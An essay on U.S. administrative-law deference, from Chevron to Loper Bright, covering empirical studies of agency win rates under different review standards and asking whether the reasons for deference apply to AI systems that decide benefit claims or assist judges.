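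The *Chevron* opinion justified deference on the grounds that clean-air regulation was technical and complex, that filling gaps in a statute meant making policy, and that the EPA answered to a president accountable to voters. In later cases the Court relied on a presumption that when Congress leaves a statute unclear, it wants the agency to resolve the uncertainty. Under that presumption, judges defer because Congress chose the agency, whether or not the agency is more likely to be right. The agency's expertise still mattered, though, because it was a main reason for supposing that Congress would choose the agency.

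Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, was blunter in private discussion with the other justices: "When I am confused, I go with the agency." The law professor Vermeule (2024) quotes the remark in *The Deference Dilemma* and praises Stevens for recognizing the limits of a lawyer's knowledge. Vermeule also thinks *Chevron*'s two steps were really one, since a reading that contradicts a clear statute can't be reasonable. Federal courts went on to cite *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank that had urged the Court to overrule the decision.

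### Narrowing the rule

The Supreme Court spent much of the following decades deciding which agency readings qualified. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), the Customs Service had ruled that day planners were "bound" diaries and therefore subject to a tariff. It announced this in a letter to the importer, one of more than 10,000 such letters that customs offices sent each year. The Court held that a reading qualified for *Chevron* deference only if Congress had given the agency power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power when it issued the reading. In practice, this usually meant a rule the public had been able to comment on or a decision made after a formal hearing. Courts could still give a letter *Skidmore* weight. Agencies therefore got more deference for readings they reached through slower, more public procedures.

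*City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013) concerned who decides the scope of an agency's authority. Federal law required local governments to rule on applications for mobile-phone masts within a "reasonable" time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set that time at 90 days for equipment on an existing mast and 150 days for other applications. Two Texas cities argued that Congress had never authorised the FCC to set such deadlines, and that judges should decide this point without deferring to the agency.

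The Court applied *Chevron* anyway. Justice Scalia reasoned that questions about an agency's authority are not a separate category, because any claim that an agency misread its statute is also a claim that it exceeded its power. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that agencies get deference only because Congress gave them authority, so a court must first decide for itself whether Congress did so. If an office applied Scalia's view to an AI that decides food-assistance claims, the AI could also settle, within reason, which claims it was authorised to decide.

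Courts had a separate doctrine for deferring to an agency's reading of its own rules, which the Supreme Court tightened in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to the early 1980s, and his claim depended on the meaning of "relevant" records in a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. A narrow majority, led by Justice Kagan, kept the doctrine but attached conditions. A judge must first exhaust the ordinary tools of interpretation and find the rule genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, represent its official position and draw on its expertise. It must also reflect the agency's considered judgement, rather than a convenient argument for the lawsuit or a change that takes people by surprise. The appeals court had deferred without checking these conditions, so the justices sent the case back.

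*Kisor* sets a stricter test for agencies than *Chevron*'s second step did, because a reasonable reading can still fail if the agency reached it in the wrong way. Vermeule describes the decision as both narrowing and stabilising the doctrine.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court reversed *Chevron*'s presumption for the most consequential questions. The EPA had the power to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and had used it to push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Court held that a step of such economic and political significance needed clear authorisation from Congress, which the agency had not shown. On any such "major question", an unclear statute now counted against the agency instead of in its favour. Vermeule points out that the judges again avoided the technical problem, since they could rule that the EPA's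 plan fell outside the statutory phrase without deciding which system was best.

### The end of Chevron

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began as a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. Federal law allows the fisheries agency to require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data for managing fish stocks. The law requires certain boats to pay for them and caps the fee for two groups at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch, but it has no payment provision for Atlantic herring boats. The agency still adopted a rule that could require herring boats to pay up to $710 a day, which it estimated could reduce an owner's annual returns by up to a fifth.

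Several family businesses sued. One appeals court found the statute not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the agency. A dissenting judge thought the statute was clear because Congress had listed who must pay and had not included herring boats. A second appeals court also upheld the rule but would not say whether it had done so at *Chevron*'s first step or its second.

The Supreme Court considered only whether to overrule *Chevron*, and six justices voted to do so. Courts must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, and they may not accept an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. They can still give that reading *Skidmore* weight. The justices sent the herring cases back to the lower courts without deciding who should pay.

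Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the APA, which prescribes deferential review for agencies' factual findings and policy choices but not for their readings of law. He inferred that Congress wanted judges to decide questions of law for themselves. He found the same approach in much older cases, where judges respected officials' readings, especially those that dated from a statute's enactment and had stayed the same since, but were never bound to adopt them.

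He then rejected the presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities. Congress may leave a statute unclear because it did not foresee a question or could not answer it, and neither shows that it meant an agency to decide. Courts also interpret unclear statutes in lawsuits that involve no agency, and they keep working until they find the best reading. Roberts saw no reason for a statute's meaning to change when an agency is involved. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, and any other reading is impermissible.

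Roberts rejected the argument from expertise, reasoning that judges are trained to resolve ambiguities in statutes and agencies have no special skill at it. When the subject is technical, the agency and the other parties can explain it to the court. An agency's view may be especially informative when it rests on facts within its expertise, but the court still decides what the statute means.

He also thought the rule had proved unworkable. Judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be before they should defer, so similar cases could come out differently depending on the judge. After *Mead* and the other refinements, some lower courts announced that *Chevron* would make no difference to the result. The Supreme Court had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016. People also could not plan around the rule, because an agency that had won with one reading could replace it with another.

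Kagan's dissent, which Justices Sotomayor and Jackson joined, relied on examples of unclear statutory language. The Fish and Wildlife Service must protect endangered species, including any "distinct" population of one. Washington State's western gray squirrels live apart from the others but differ little from them genetically, and the word "distinct" does not settle which of those facts matters. Medicare adjusts its payments to hospitals for wage levels in each "geographic area", which could be a city, a county or something larger. Another statute called for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" at the Grand Canyon, which required someone to decide how many flights over it to allow.

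Kagan argued that Congress had not, in any real sense, fixed a single best answer to such questions. Someone has to choose among reasonable readings, and she thought Congress would usually want the agency to do it. The Service knows about squirrels and has applied "distinct" to other species. The department that runs Medicare can calculate how much hospitals would be paid under each definition and ask them about it. Deciding how many flights to allow over the canyon means trading off competing goods, and voters can hold a president responsible for his officials' choice but can't hold a judge responsible.

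Roberts had called *Chevron*'s presumption about Congress a fiction. Kagan answered that courts use many such presumptions and that Congress legislates with them in mind. For example, courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. She also noted that the APA does not expressly prescribe de novo review of legal questions. Because Congress could have abolished *Chevron* at any time in forty years, she thought the Court needed an unusually strong reason to do so itself.

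Roberts's account suits some statutes better, and Kagan's suits others. The herring dispute fits Roberts's, because a lawyer can compare the provisions on who pays for observers, and expertise in herring would not help. The canyon fits Kagan's, because close reading cannot determine how many flights "natural quiet" allows. *Chevron* made judges defer in both situations, and its critics were right that ambiguity alone is a poor sign of which kind of question a court is facing. But a judge who concludes that the statute sets one best number of flights is making policy.

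### Expertise and authority

Kagan told her colleagues at the hearing that agencies know things courts do not. Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2025), in *Judicial Humility and Reticence in Administrative Law*, dispute how much deference that justifies. The two, who are lawyers at the conservative Heritage Foundation, borrow a test from another lawyer, Paul Ray, under which deferring to expertise makes sense only if the agency has it, the decision requires it, the agency used it, and the court neither has it nor can reasonably acquire it. They say the Supreme Court regularly checks the first three conditions but judges mostly take the last for granted.

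They think that condition usually fails. An agency's scientists learned most of what they know from other people and can teach it to others. Before a rule comes out, they already have to explain it to political appointees and to officials elsewhere in government, many of whom have little training in the subject. Fitzhenry and Canaparo see no reason why the same scientists couldn't explain it to a judge. They don't want judges to replace an agency's purely factual findings with their own, but they argue that a better-informed judge could distinguish those findings from the value judgements the agency has presented with them.

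Vermeule, writing shortly before *Loper Bright*, doubts that explanation is enough, because experts disagree. A court defining "unreasonable risk" will hear competing accounts from the agency and its opponents, all prepared by capable people. Under *Skidmore*, the judge must decide which account is most persuasive, and that requires some of the knowledge she lacked when she sought advice. Under *Chevron*, she did not have to choose among the experts because Congress had already chosen the agency.

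A judge may give weight to an agency's answer because the agency is likely to be right, or accept it because Congress gave the agency the power to decide. Vermeule calls the first ground for deference epistemic and the second authority-based. Either ground could apply to an AI system without the other. A system that calculates household income more accurately than any caseworker has earned some trust about income, but it can settle the figure only if the state has given it the authority to do so.

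Fitzhenry and Canaparo are convincing on whether judges can learn what they need in a single case. Their comparison with political appointees is weaker, since an appointee hears mainly from people on her own side of the argument, while a judge hears from rival experts. But judges and juries choose between rival experts in medical-negligence trials all the time, and nobody concludes that they should defer to the hospital. Vermeule's better argument is from authority, but it depends on Congress having actually chosen the agency, and Roberts said an ambiguous statute can't prove that it did.

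Vermeule thought judges were under pressure both to defer to agencies and to stop deferring. He called this the deference dilemma, and because of it he did not expect the Court simply to keep *Chevron*. People accept the power of agencies partly because a court can check that they obey the law, and a court that openly accepts agencies' readings of the law seems to have given up that check. But judges also dread having to define terms like "best system of emission reduction" themselves, and if every lower court did so independently, the Supreme Court would have many more conflicting readings to resolve.

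Vermeule predicted that one option for the Court was to overrule *Chevron* by name but keep much of it one statute at a time, which he called "retail *Chevron*". A court would read the statute afresh and might conclude that Congress had left the choice to the agency. If so, it would uphold any reasonable choice the agency made, and could truthfully say that it was enforcing its own reading of the law.

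### What courts still leave to agencies

The *Loper Bright* opinion allows for that. Roberts noted that Congress sometimes tells an agency to define a term. For example, it exempted certain paid companions from wage law and left the Secretary of Labor to specify which ones. Other statutes use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that leave an agency some flexibility. In these cases the court decides how far the agency's authority extends, then checks that the agency stayed within it and reasoned properly, as *State Farm* required in 1983. Roberts cited a 1983 article by the law professor Henry Monaghan on the court's role in setting those limits. Vermeule had based his prediction on the same article.

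How much of *Chevron* survives in this form depends on how readily judges find that Congress delegated a choice. "Reasonable" is an easy case because Roberts listed it. "Distinct" and "natural quiet" are harder, and his only test for them is to find the statute's best reading. Two judges who disagreed in 2015 about whether a statute was ambiguous could now disagree about whether it delegates.

The Court also said that decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron*, including the one on the EPA's bubble, remain binding precedents. A challenger can't reopen them merely by pointing out that the judges deferred.

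Courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy, as *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) confirmed. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after producing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court faulted the board for not saying enough about the extra drilling and refining the line might lead to. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, though three justices did so for narrower reasons. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that judges decide for themselves what the environmental statute means, but should give agencies substantial deference on how detailed a report should be and which distant effects it should cover, because those are judgements of fact and policy.

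Congress can set the standard of review itself, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) shows. Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and sworn to kill the whole family, that men kept threatening him after he moved, and that one attacked him when he visited his home town. To qualify for asylum, he had to show "persecution" or a well-founded fear of it. An immigration judge, who works for the executive branch, believed his account but ruled against him. The judge applied a test that counts death threats as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm, and Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical or psychological evidence of such suffering or harm. The judge also thought he had been safe when he stayed away from his home area.

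The facts were undisputed, so the issue on appeal was whether they amounted to persecution. This was a mixed question, like the one about the surgeon's purchase in *Lakeridge*. Appeals courts had disagreed about how to review it. *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access* (Valdez, 2026) counts six that decided it de novo and five that used the substantial-evidence standard, although the justices observed that the six had not always been consistent.

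All nine justices chose substantial-evidence review, under which a court may overturn the agency's conclusion about persecution only if any reasonable adjudicator "would be compelled to conclude to the contrary". Jackson, who had dissented in *Loper Bright*, wrote the opinion and took that test from the immigration statute. The statute applies the test to "findings of fact", and Urias-Orellana's lawyers argued that applying a legal standard to agreed facts is not fact-finding. But in a 1992 case the Court had applied similar statutory language to the persecution question as a whole, and four years later Congress adopted wording close to the Court's own. Jackson concluded that Congress had meant to keep that approach. *Loper Bright* did not apply because the immigration statute required deference. Nobody had challenged the legal test for death threats, and the government accepted that courts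 decide purely legal questions of that kind without deferring to the agency.

Courts sometimes defer more even when more is at stake. In *Bose*, the Supreme Court looked closely at a finding about a loudspeaker review because a mistake might discourage truthful speech. A mistaken asylum denial can lead to someone's death, yet courts defer more to the agency's conclusion because Congress required it and the justices enforced that requirement. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) treats the asylum ruling as a forerunner of three decisions near the end of the same term that gave the executive extraordinary deference on immigration enforcement.

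The immigration statute settled the matter, so the justices did not have to explain how *Loper Bright* affects mixed questions elsewhere. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) pointed out the omission within days. The older cases are little help. In 1944, the year of *Skidmore*, the Court deferred to a labour board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees" but refused to defer to a price regulator about whether a warehouse was a "public utility". Roberts discussed both decisions in *Loper Bright* and conceded that the Court had been far from consistent.

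## Does telling judges how far to defer change their rulings?

If judges follow the standards the Supreme Court sets, agencies should have won more often after *Chevron* in 1984 and less often after *Loper Bright* in 2024. Legal scholars have tested this by counting the results of thousands of cases, and their counts conflict.

### Win rates under each standard

The best evidence that the standard matters comes from Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017). They searched for every published federal appeals decision from 2003 to 2013 that referred to Chevron deference, and found 1,558 agency readings of statutes in those decisions. For each reading, they recorded which standard the court applied and whether the agency won. Courts upheld 71 percent of the readings overall, but the rate varied widely with the standard.

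| Standard the court applied | Share of readings | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron deference | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| None (the court declined to choose) | 6.9% | 66.4% |
| Skidmore weight | 10.8% | 56.0% |
| De novo review | 7.5% | 38.5% |

Agencies won twice as often under Chevron deference as under de novo review. Across all cases where the court did not apply Chevron, they won 53.6 percent of the time, nearly 24 percentage points less than under Chevron.

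Two earlier surveys of the research had found almost no difference. Richard Pierce, a law professor, compared several studies in 2011. Barnett and Walker report that agencies' win rates in those studies ranged from 55 to 71 percent under Skidmore and from 64 to 81 percent under Chevron, while the only figure for de novo review was 66 percent. Because the ranges overlapped, Pierce concluded that the choice of doctrine was not an important cause of outcomes. In *Reasonable Agencies* (2010), Zaring found that courts upheld agencies slightly more than two-thirds of the time whatever standard they used. He combined his own sample of 226 cases with more than a dozen other studies, totaling 5,081 cases, according to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend each other's work. He proposed that courts replace the separate standards with a single question, whether the agency had acted reasonably,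 and returned to the idea in *Rule by Reasonableness* (2014).

These surveys are weak evidence about how appeals courts review agencies' readings of statutes. Pierce's only figure for de novo review came from the Supreme Court. Zaring's own 226 cases concerned agencies' findings of fact, which courts review leniently under both of the tests he compared. Barnett and Walker compared the standards within the same courts and years.

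The Supreme Court seems to behave differently. William Eskridge and Lauren Baer, whose study of 1,014 decisions supplied Pierce's figure, found that agencies won there 76 percent of the time under Chevron, 74 percent under Skidmore and 66 percent under de novo review. The justices also applied Chevron in only about a quarter of the cases that seemed to call for it. Barnett and Walker suggest that the doctrine may have served mainly to help the Supreme Court supervise lower courts. Appeals judges who ignored Chevron risked reversal, a risk the justices did not face.

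### Judges choose the standard as well as the result

Barnett and Walker acknowledge that their figures can't show that the standard caused the result. A judge who dislikes an agency's reading may be able to pick a less deferential standard. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) gives the extreme example of judges who cite Chevron only when they already agree with the agency. Agencies would then win every Chevron case even though the doctrine hadn't changed any rulings.

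The figures for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, somewhat fit that description. It applied Chevron to only 61 percent of the agency interpretations in the sample, against 89 percent in the D.C. Circuit. Agencies won 88 percent of the time when it applied Chevron, the highest rate in the country, and their win rate was nearly 50 percentage points lower when it did not. That works out to an overall win rate of about 69 percent, close to the national average. Judges who applied Chevron mainly when they agreed with the agency would produce this pattern, but so could judges who took the limits on the doctrine more seriously.

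Chevron's two steps also raise doubt about whether telling judges to defer changes their rulings. Agencies won 94 percent of the time when courts found the statute unclear and went on to the second step, but only 39 percent when courts stopped at the first, almost exactly the de novo rate. A judge could therefore apply Chevron and still have the freedom of de novo review by finding the statute clear.

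Barnett and Walker don't think judges often chose the standard strategically. *Mead* had limited which agency readings qualified for Chevron, and appeals courts applied the doctrine to conservative and liberal readings at almost the same rate (74 and 75 percent). But those averages could hide conservative judges favouring conservative readings and liberal judges favouring liberal ones. Barnett, Walker and Christina Boyd later studied how judges chose the standard, and Stiglitz cites their results as evidence that politics influenced the choice.

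Stiglitz avoided the problem by ignoring which cases the judges cited. He started with about 500,000 published Supreme Court and federal appeals court decisions since 1875, and used language models to pick out some 28,000 that involved an agency's reading of a statute. Law students labelled several hundred decisions by whether the agency had won, and he trained a model on their labels to classify the rest. The method makes some mistakes. Its classification of a well-known 1941 Supreme Court case, for example, was uncertain.

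Before 1937, when judges decided questions of law for themselves, according to the Supreme Court, agencies won about 60 percent of these cases in the appeals courts. They won about the same share under Chevron. Stiglitz also compared shorter periods, from five to forty years, on either side of the 1984 Chevron decision, and in some tests compared how the same judges ruled before and after it. With one exception, he could rule out an effect of 5 percentage points or more in the appeals courts. That is roughly how much an agency's chances of winning would change if its case moved at random from one regional appeals court to another.

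### Agencies and challengers adapt

The standard of review could have an effect even if agencies' win rate doesn't change, because agencies know the standard when they decide how far to stretch a statute. Walker surveyed 128 officials who draft agency rules and found some support for the idea that agencies read statutes more aggressively if they expect Chevron deference.

Stiglitz models the consequences formally. An agency chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each judge has a limit on the same scale and rejects any reading above it, but the agency doesn't know which judge it will get. If the judges' limits are spread evenly along the scale, a reading of boldness *x* is upheld with probability 1 − *x*. The agency gains *x* if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its expected gain is *x*(1 − *x*). This is greatest at *x* = 0.5, so the agency chooses that reading and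 wins half its cases.

Now suppose the law requires every judge to accept readings up to 0.2 beyond her own limit. If the agency kept its reading at 0.5, it would win 70 percent of the time. But its expected gain is now *x*(1.2 − *x*), which is greatest at a bolder reading of 0.6, where it wins 60 percent of the time. The win rate rises by 10 points instead of 20 because the agency uses half of its extra latitude to take a bolder position.

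Stiglitz accepts that this kind of adaptation may have hidden some of Chevron's effect, but he doubts that it hid much, because the win rate hardly changed even in the first five years, before agencies had fully adjusted, and several agencies did worse afterwards.

The standard of review also affects whether the losing side appeals. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 losing parties appeal findings of fact under de novo review and 16 succeed. Under clear-error review, their lawyers would advise most of them not to appeal, so perhaps 10 appeal and 4 succeed. The appeals court overturns 40 percent of the findings it reviews under either standard, but 12 more findings stand under clear-error review. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the cases people fight to the end tend to be close ones whatever the legal rule, because parties settle or drop those with an obvious winner.

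Stiglitz thinks this matters less for agencies, because an industry facing a rule that costs it $100 million a year will usually sue even with poor odds. A former head of the EPA said 80 percent of its rules over ten years had ended in litigation, although other researchers have suggested a lower rate. Disputes that never reached court could still distort the comparison. If a quarter of disputes stayed out of court before the 1937 change and 40 percent did afterwards, Stiglitz calculates that the true effect could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to an 11-point rise.

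### The first results since Loper Bright

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* and found that agencies won 52 of them, or 57 percent. They counted a win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason. They wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours strong regulation, and they do not explain how they selected the cases.

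| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| A Chevron-era precedent settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 |
| The statute left the choice to the agency | 18 | 16 |
| The court found the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |

Agencies won nearly every case in which the court found that Congress had left them a choice, and lost most of the cases in which it found the statute clear. Results split similarly between Chevron's two steps, and here too the judges may have chosen the category after deciding who should win. Skidmore weight made no visible difference. Courts considered it in 15 of the last 49 cases, and agencies won eight of those 15, about the same rate as in the other 34.

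Goodwin and Holm call 57 percent a significant decrease from the Chevron years, for which several studies put the rate above 70 percent. In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), Ryan Mulvey accepts their figure but welcomes the fall. His organisation wants tighter limits on agencies, and he argues that Chevron encouraged them to exceed their authority. He concedes that "determined judges" can always bring back something like Chevron by finding that Congress left a choice to the agency.

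Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department lawyer, told a tax conference in January 2026 that agencies' win rate had held steady at around 60 percent, according to Shaw (2026), *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'*. Her department defends agencies in court, and Shaw does not give the source of Clayton's figures.

Whether the rate fell depends largely on which earlier figure is used for comparison. Barnett and Walker's 71 percent comes from cases that mentioned Chevron. In Stiglitz's wider sample, the Chevron-era rate in the appeals courts was about 60 percent. If Goodwin and Holm's cases were a random sample, the margin of error around their result would run from about 47 to 67 percent, which includes Stiglitz's figure but not Barnett and Walker's.

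Even a real fall in agencies' win rate might not last. Many of the agency readings that courts reviewed in those 14 months must have dated from the Chevron years, when agencies could expect deference. In Stiglitz's model, an agency that had chosen 0.6 would win only 40 percent of the time if judges stopped deferring, but it would win half its cases again once it retreated to 0.5. Agencies have begun to adjust in at least one respect. Shamik Trivedi, a Treasury official, told the same conference that his department now explains its legal authority more clearly at the start of a new rule.

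### Reversals in patent cases

Patent law provides a second test, in which trial judges are the first decision-makers. A patent ends with numbered claims that define what its owner can stop others from making, and many lawsuits depend on what a few words in a claim mean. One appeals court, the Federal Circuit, hears nearly all of the appeals. In *Cybor v. FAS Technologies* (1998), it decided to review trial judges' readings of claims entirely de novo, including any findings about how engineers or chemists use a term.

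Kimberly Moore, then a law professor, found in *Markman Eight Years Later* (2005) that the Federal Circuit rejected about a third of the patent claim readings it reviewed. Critics blamed de novo review. But J. Jonas Anderson and Peter Menell showed in *Informal Deference* (2014) that the reversal rate fell substantially after 2005, even though the official standard stayed the same. They suggested that the appeals judges had started deferring without announcing it.

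The Supreme Court changed the standard in *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), requiring clear-error review of trial judges' factual findings about what patent terms mean. A patent on the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone specified a "molecular weight" but not which of three ways to calculate it. The claim was invalid if the term had no clear meaning. The trial judge believed Teva's expert about how a chemist would understand the term and upheld the claim. The Federal Circuit reversed without deferring to that finding, so the Supreme Court sent the case back for review under the new standard. Five months later, in an opinion by Moore, who was by then a judge, the Federal Circuit accepted the trial judge's scientific findings but still ruled the claim invalid.

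Appeals judges can also avoid the new standard quite easily, because they still owe the trial judge's reading no deference if they rely only on the patent itself and its official history.

### Standards and workload

Stiglitz suspects that judges' workload affects agencies' chances more than the official standard does. A judge has a few recent law graduates to help her but no scientists. Agreeing with the agency, which has usually compiled a detailed record, is often the quickest way to finish a complicated case. Justice Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft *Chevron* opinion, apparently relieved that he could stop thinking about the matter. A judge who cares strongly about a case can put in the work to rule against the agency, and every standard leaves her some room to do so.

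If Stiglitz is right, agencies should win less often when judges have more time. He proposes testing this on two reforms, the law clerk that Congress gave each federal appeals judge in 1930 and the 35 percent increase in appeals judgeships in 1978, but leaves the tests for future work.

The standard of review surely decides some cases. The judges in *In re McLinn* indicated that it would decide theirs, and a few such cases in every hundred would barely show in the win rates. But the data give little reason to think that announcing a new standard will change most results, particularly when reviewers can choose how to classify the question and have no more time to answer it. The ideal test, as Stiglitz notes, would assign standards to judges at random, which is not possible in the courts. An office that reviews AI decisions could run such a test by giving caseworkers the same files and randomly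 assigning them different instructions. Researchers have already run experiments on how people review an AI's advice.

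## Do the reasons for deferring hold for an AI?

Appeals courts defer to trial judges on facts because trial judges were closer to the evidence, because they have experience finding facts, and because redoing their work takes too many resources. Judge Scott Schlegel, who sits on a state appeals court in Louisiana, doubts that these reasons hold once an AI has helped make the decision. He makes a case for appeals judges deciding afresh every question that AI helped a trial judge answer. This would extend de novo review from questions of law to findings of fact, rulings on evidence and the calculation of damages.

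Schlegel argues that the usual reasons for deference concern things a judge does in the courtroom, such as deciding whether a witness is believable, and may not fully apply when an AI does part of that work. An appeals court can test a human judge's stated reasoning, but it can't see how an AI weighed the evidence. It usually can't inspect the AI's training data either, so a bias in that data could affect a ruling without showing in the record. He also thinks that deferring to a machine conflicts with the "human-centric nature of our justice system". He concedes that more fresh review would add to appeals courts' work and could slow cases, and he would reconsider the standard if AI systems became easier to explain.

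Schlegel's proposal is too broad. Suppose the judge in the baker's case had watched both witnesses testify and used AI only to put the phone records in date order. He would still have seen the baker and the manager contradict each other, and the appeals judges would not have. Fresh review would lose that advantage just because he used AI for a clerical task. The argument for fresh review is stronger when the AI makes the finding itself, as in the food-assistance office. Even there, it shows only that some of the reasons for deferring to a trial judge don't apply to the AI. There may be other reasons to defer to the AI, and whoever decides afresh may be worse at the question than the AI was.

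### Closeness to the evidence

An AI can read material that its reviewer has no time for. If a claimant's file contains 300 pages of pay slips, letters and notes from earlier applications, the AI has processed all of them, while a caseworker with forty denials to sign may have read only the last few. The caseworker is then further from the evidence than the AI, much as an appeals judge is further from it than a trial judge.

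But the AI has only the file, while the caseworker can phone the claimant and ask who does the cooking. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a file can leave out. The researchers studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and built simple models of how each magistrate decided, using court data such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of rulings fitted none of the good models. The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings. In every case, the mismatch came from an error in the data, charges in another county that the data did not include, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had entered.

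A system that worked from the data alone could not have taken those details into account. For the remaining cases, the court data were usually enough to predict the decision. Simple rules matched at least 85 percent of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. This shows that the magistrates seldom needed anything outside the file to reach their decisions, though not that the decisions were right. An office could therefore defer more readily on routine claims than on claims where the file may omit something important, provided it can tell them apart.

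Anyone with access to an AI system can also repeat its reading, unlike a judge's. Nobody can put the engineer in *Bose* back on the stand and watch him as the trial judge did, which is one reason to trust the judge who was there. A caseworker can run the same file again, give it to a different model, or take out the brother's pay slip to see whether the denial changes. This weakens the claim that she must rely on the AI because it detected something she can't.

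Having the AI read the file again is a poor test of accuracy, though. An AI that mistook a weekly wage for a monthly one may well repeat the mistake, and the second answer would look like confirmation. The caseworker learns more by reading the page the AI relied on.

### Experience

In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court assumed that judges who spend their careers finding facts become good at it. An AI has no such career, but researchers have begun to measure how well AI answers particular kinds of questions, and the results vary sharply with the kind of question.

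AI systems do well when a settled rule supplies the answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy. The 31 American federal judges who had taken the same test were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, describes the effect of sympathy on them as marginal. In another experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

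Posner did not conclude that AI should replace judges. He told his audience that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether they would want law students as judges. How much this rigidity matters depends on the task. Sympathy should not affect the sum of four weekly wages. But if the rules allow an office to accept a late pay slip, an AI that refuses every one is not using that discretion.

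Other questions have no rule to follow. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 AI models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the length of a traffic stop. They surveyed 500 people about the same things, asking roughly half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal one. The models' answers generally tracked the people's. Where they differed, the models' answers often favoured governments and companies.

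| What is a reasonable amount? | People's median answer | Models' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person may wait for trial on a criminal charge | 6 | 12 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer may stop a former worker from joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |

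The models also agreed with one another far more than people did. Nearly all of them answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat for repairs, as if the law set a fixed number. The researchers gave the models no facts about a particular case and told them not to show their reasoning, and all the models were from 2024 or 2025. Current models given a full case file might do better.

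An AI can match people fairly well on legal questions and still not earn deference. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that three models' answers to one set of legal questions differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, while a typical person's differed by 21 to 23 points. If the average answer is the target, a caseworker who answers like a typical person has no reason to prefer the AI's view to her own.

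Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for interpreting legal texts in judges' chambers, a use that some scholars and judges have proposed. An essay in Lawfare argues that no AI could give an objective reading of the US Constitution, because more data would not settle the disputes about it. Courts would decide such questions afresh anyway, so these criticisms matter most to an office that plans to let an AI interpret its rules.

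Two systems that predict who will reoffend or miss a court date can differ greatly in how well they do it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a bail study in which an algorithm did better than judges, particularly with high-risk defendants. In another study, the recommendations of a risk-scoring tool called the PSA were wrong more often than the decisions judges made alone, and the tool more often predicted new crimes that did not happen. If the second court had deferred to its tool because of the first court's results, its decisions would have been less accurate.

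Competence can also vary within a single piece of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 of access to the AI model and extra money for computing. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests, and one had drawn a sweeping negative conclusion from a few failures.

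The agents also reviewed their own drafts and found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. But they listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, then added caveats when they should have started again. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own favoured answers to the questions. A repeat of one experiment with a different model had similar results.

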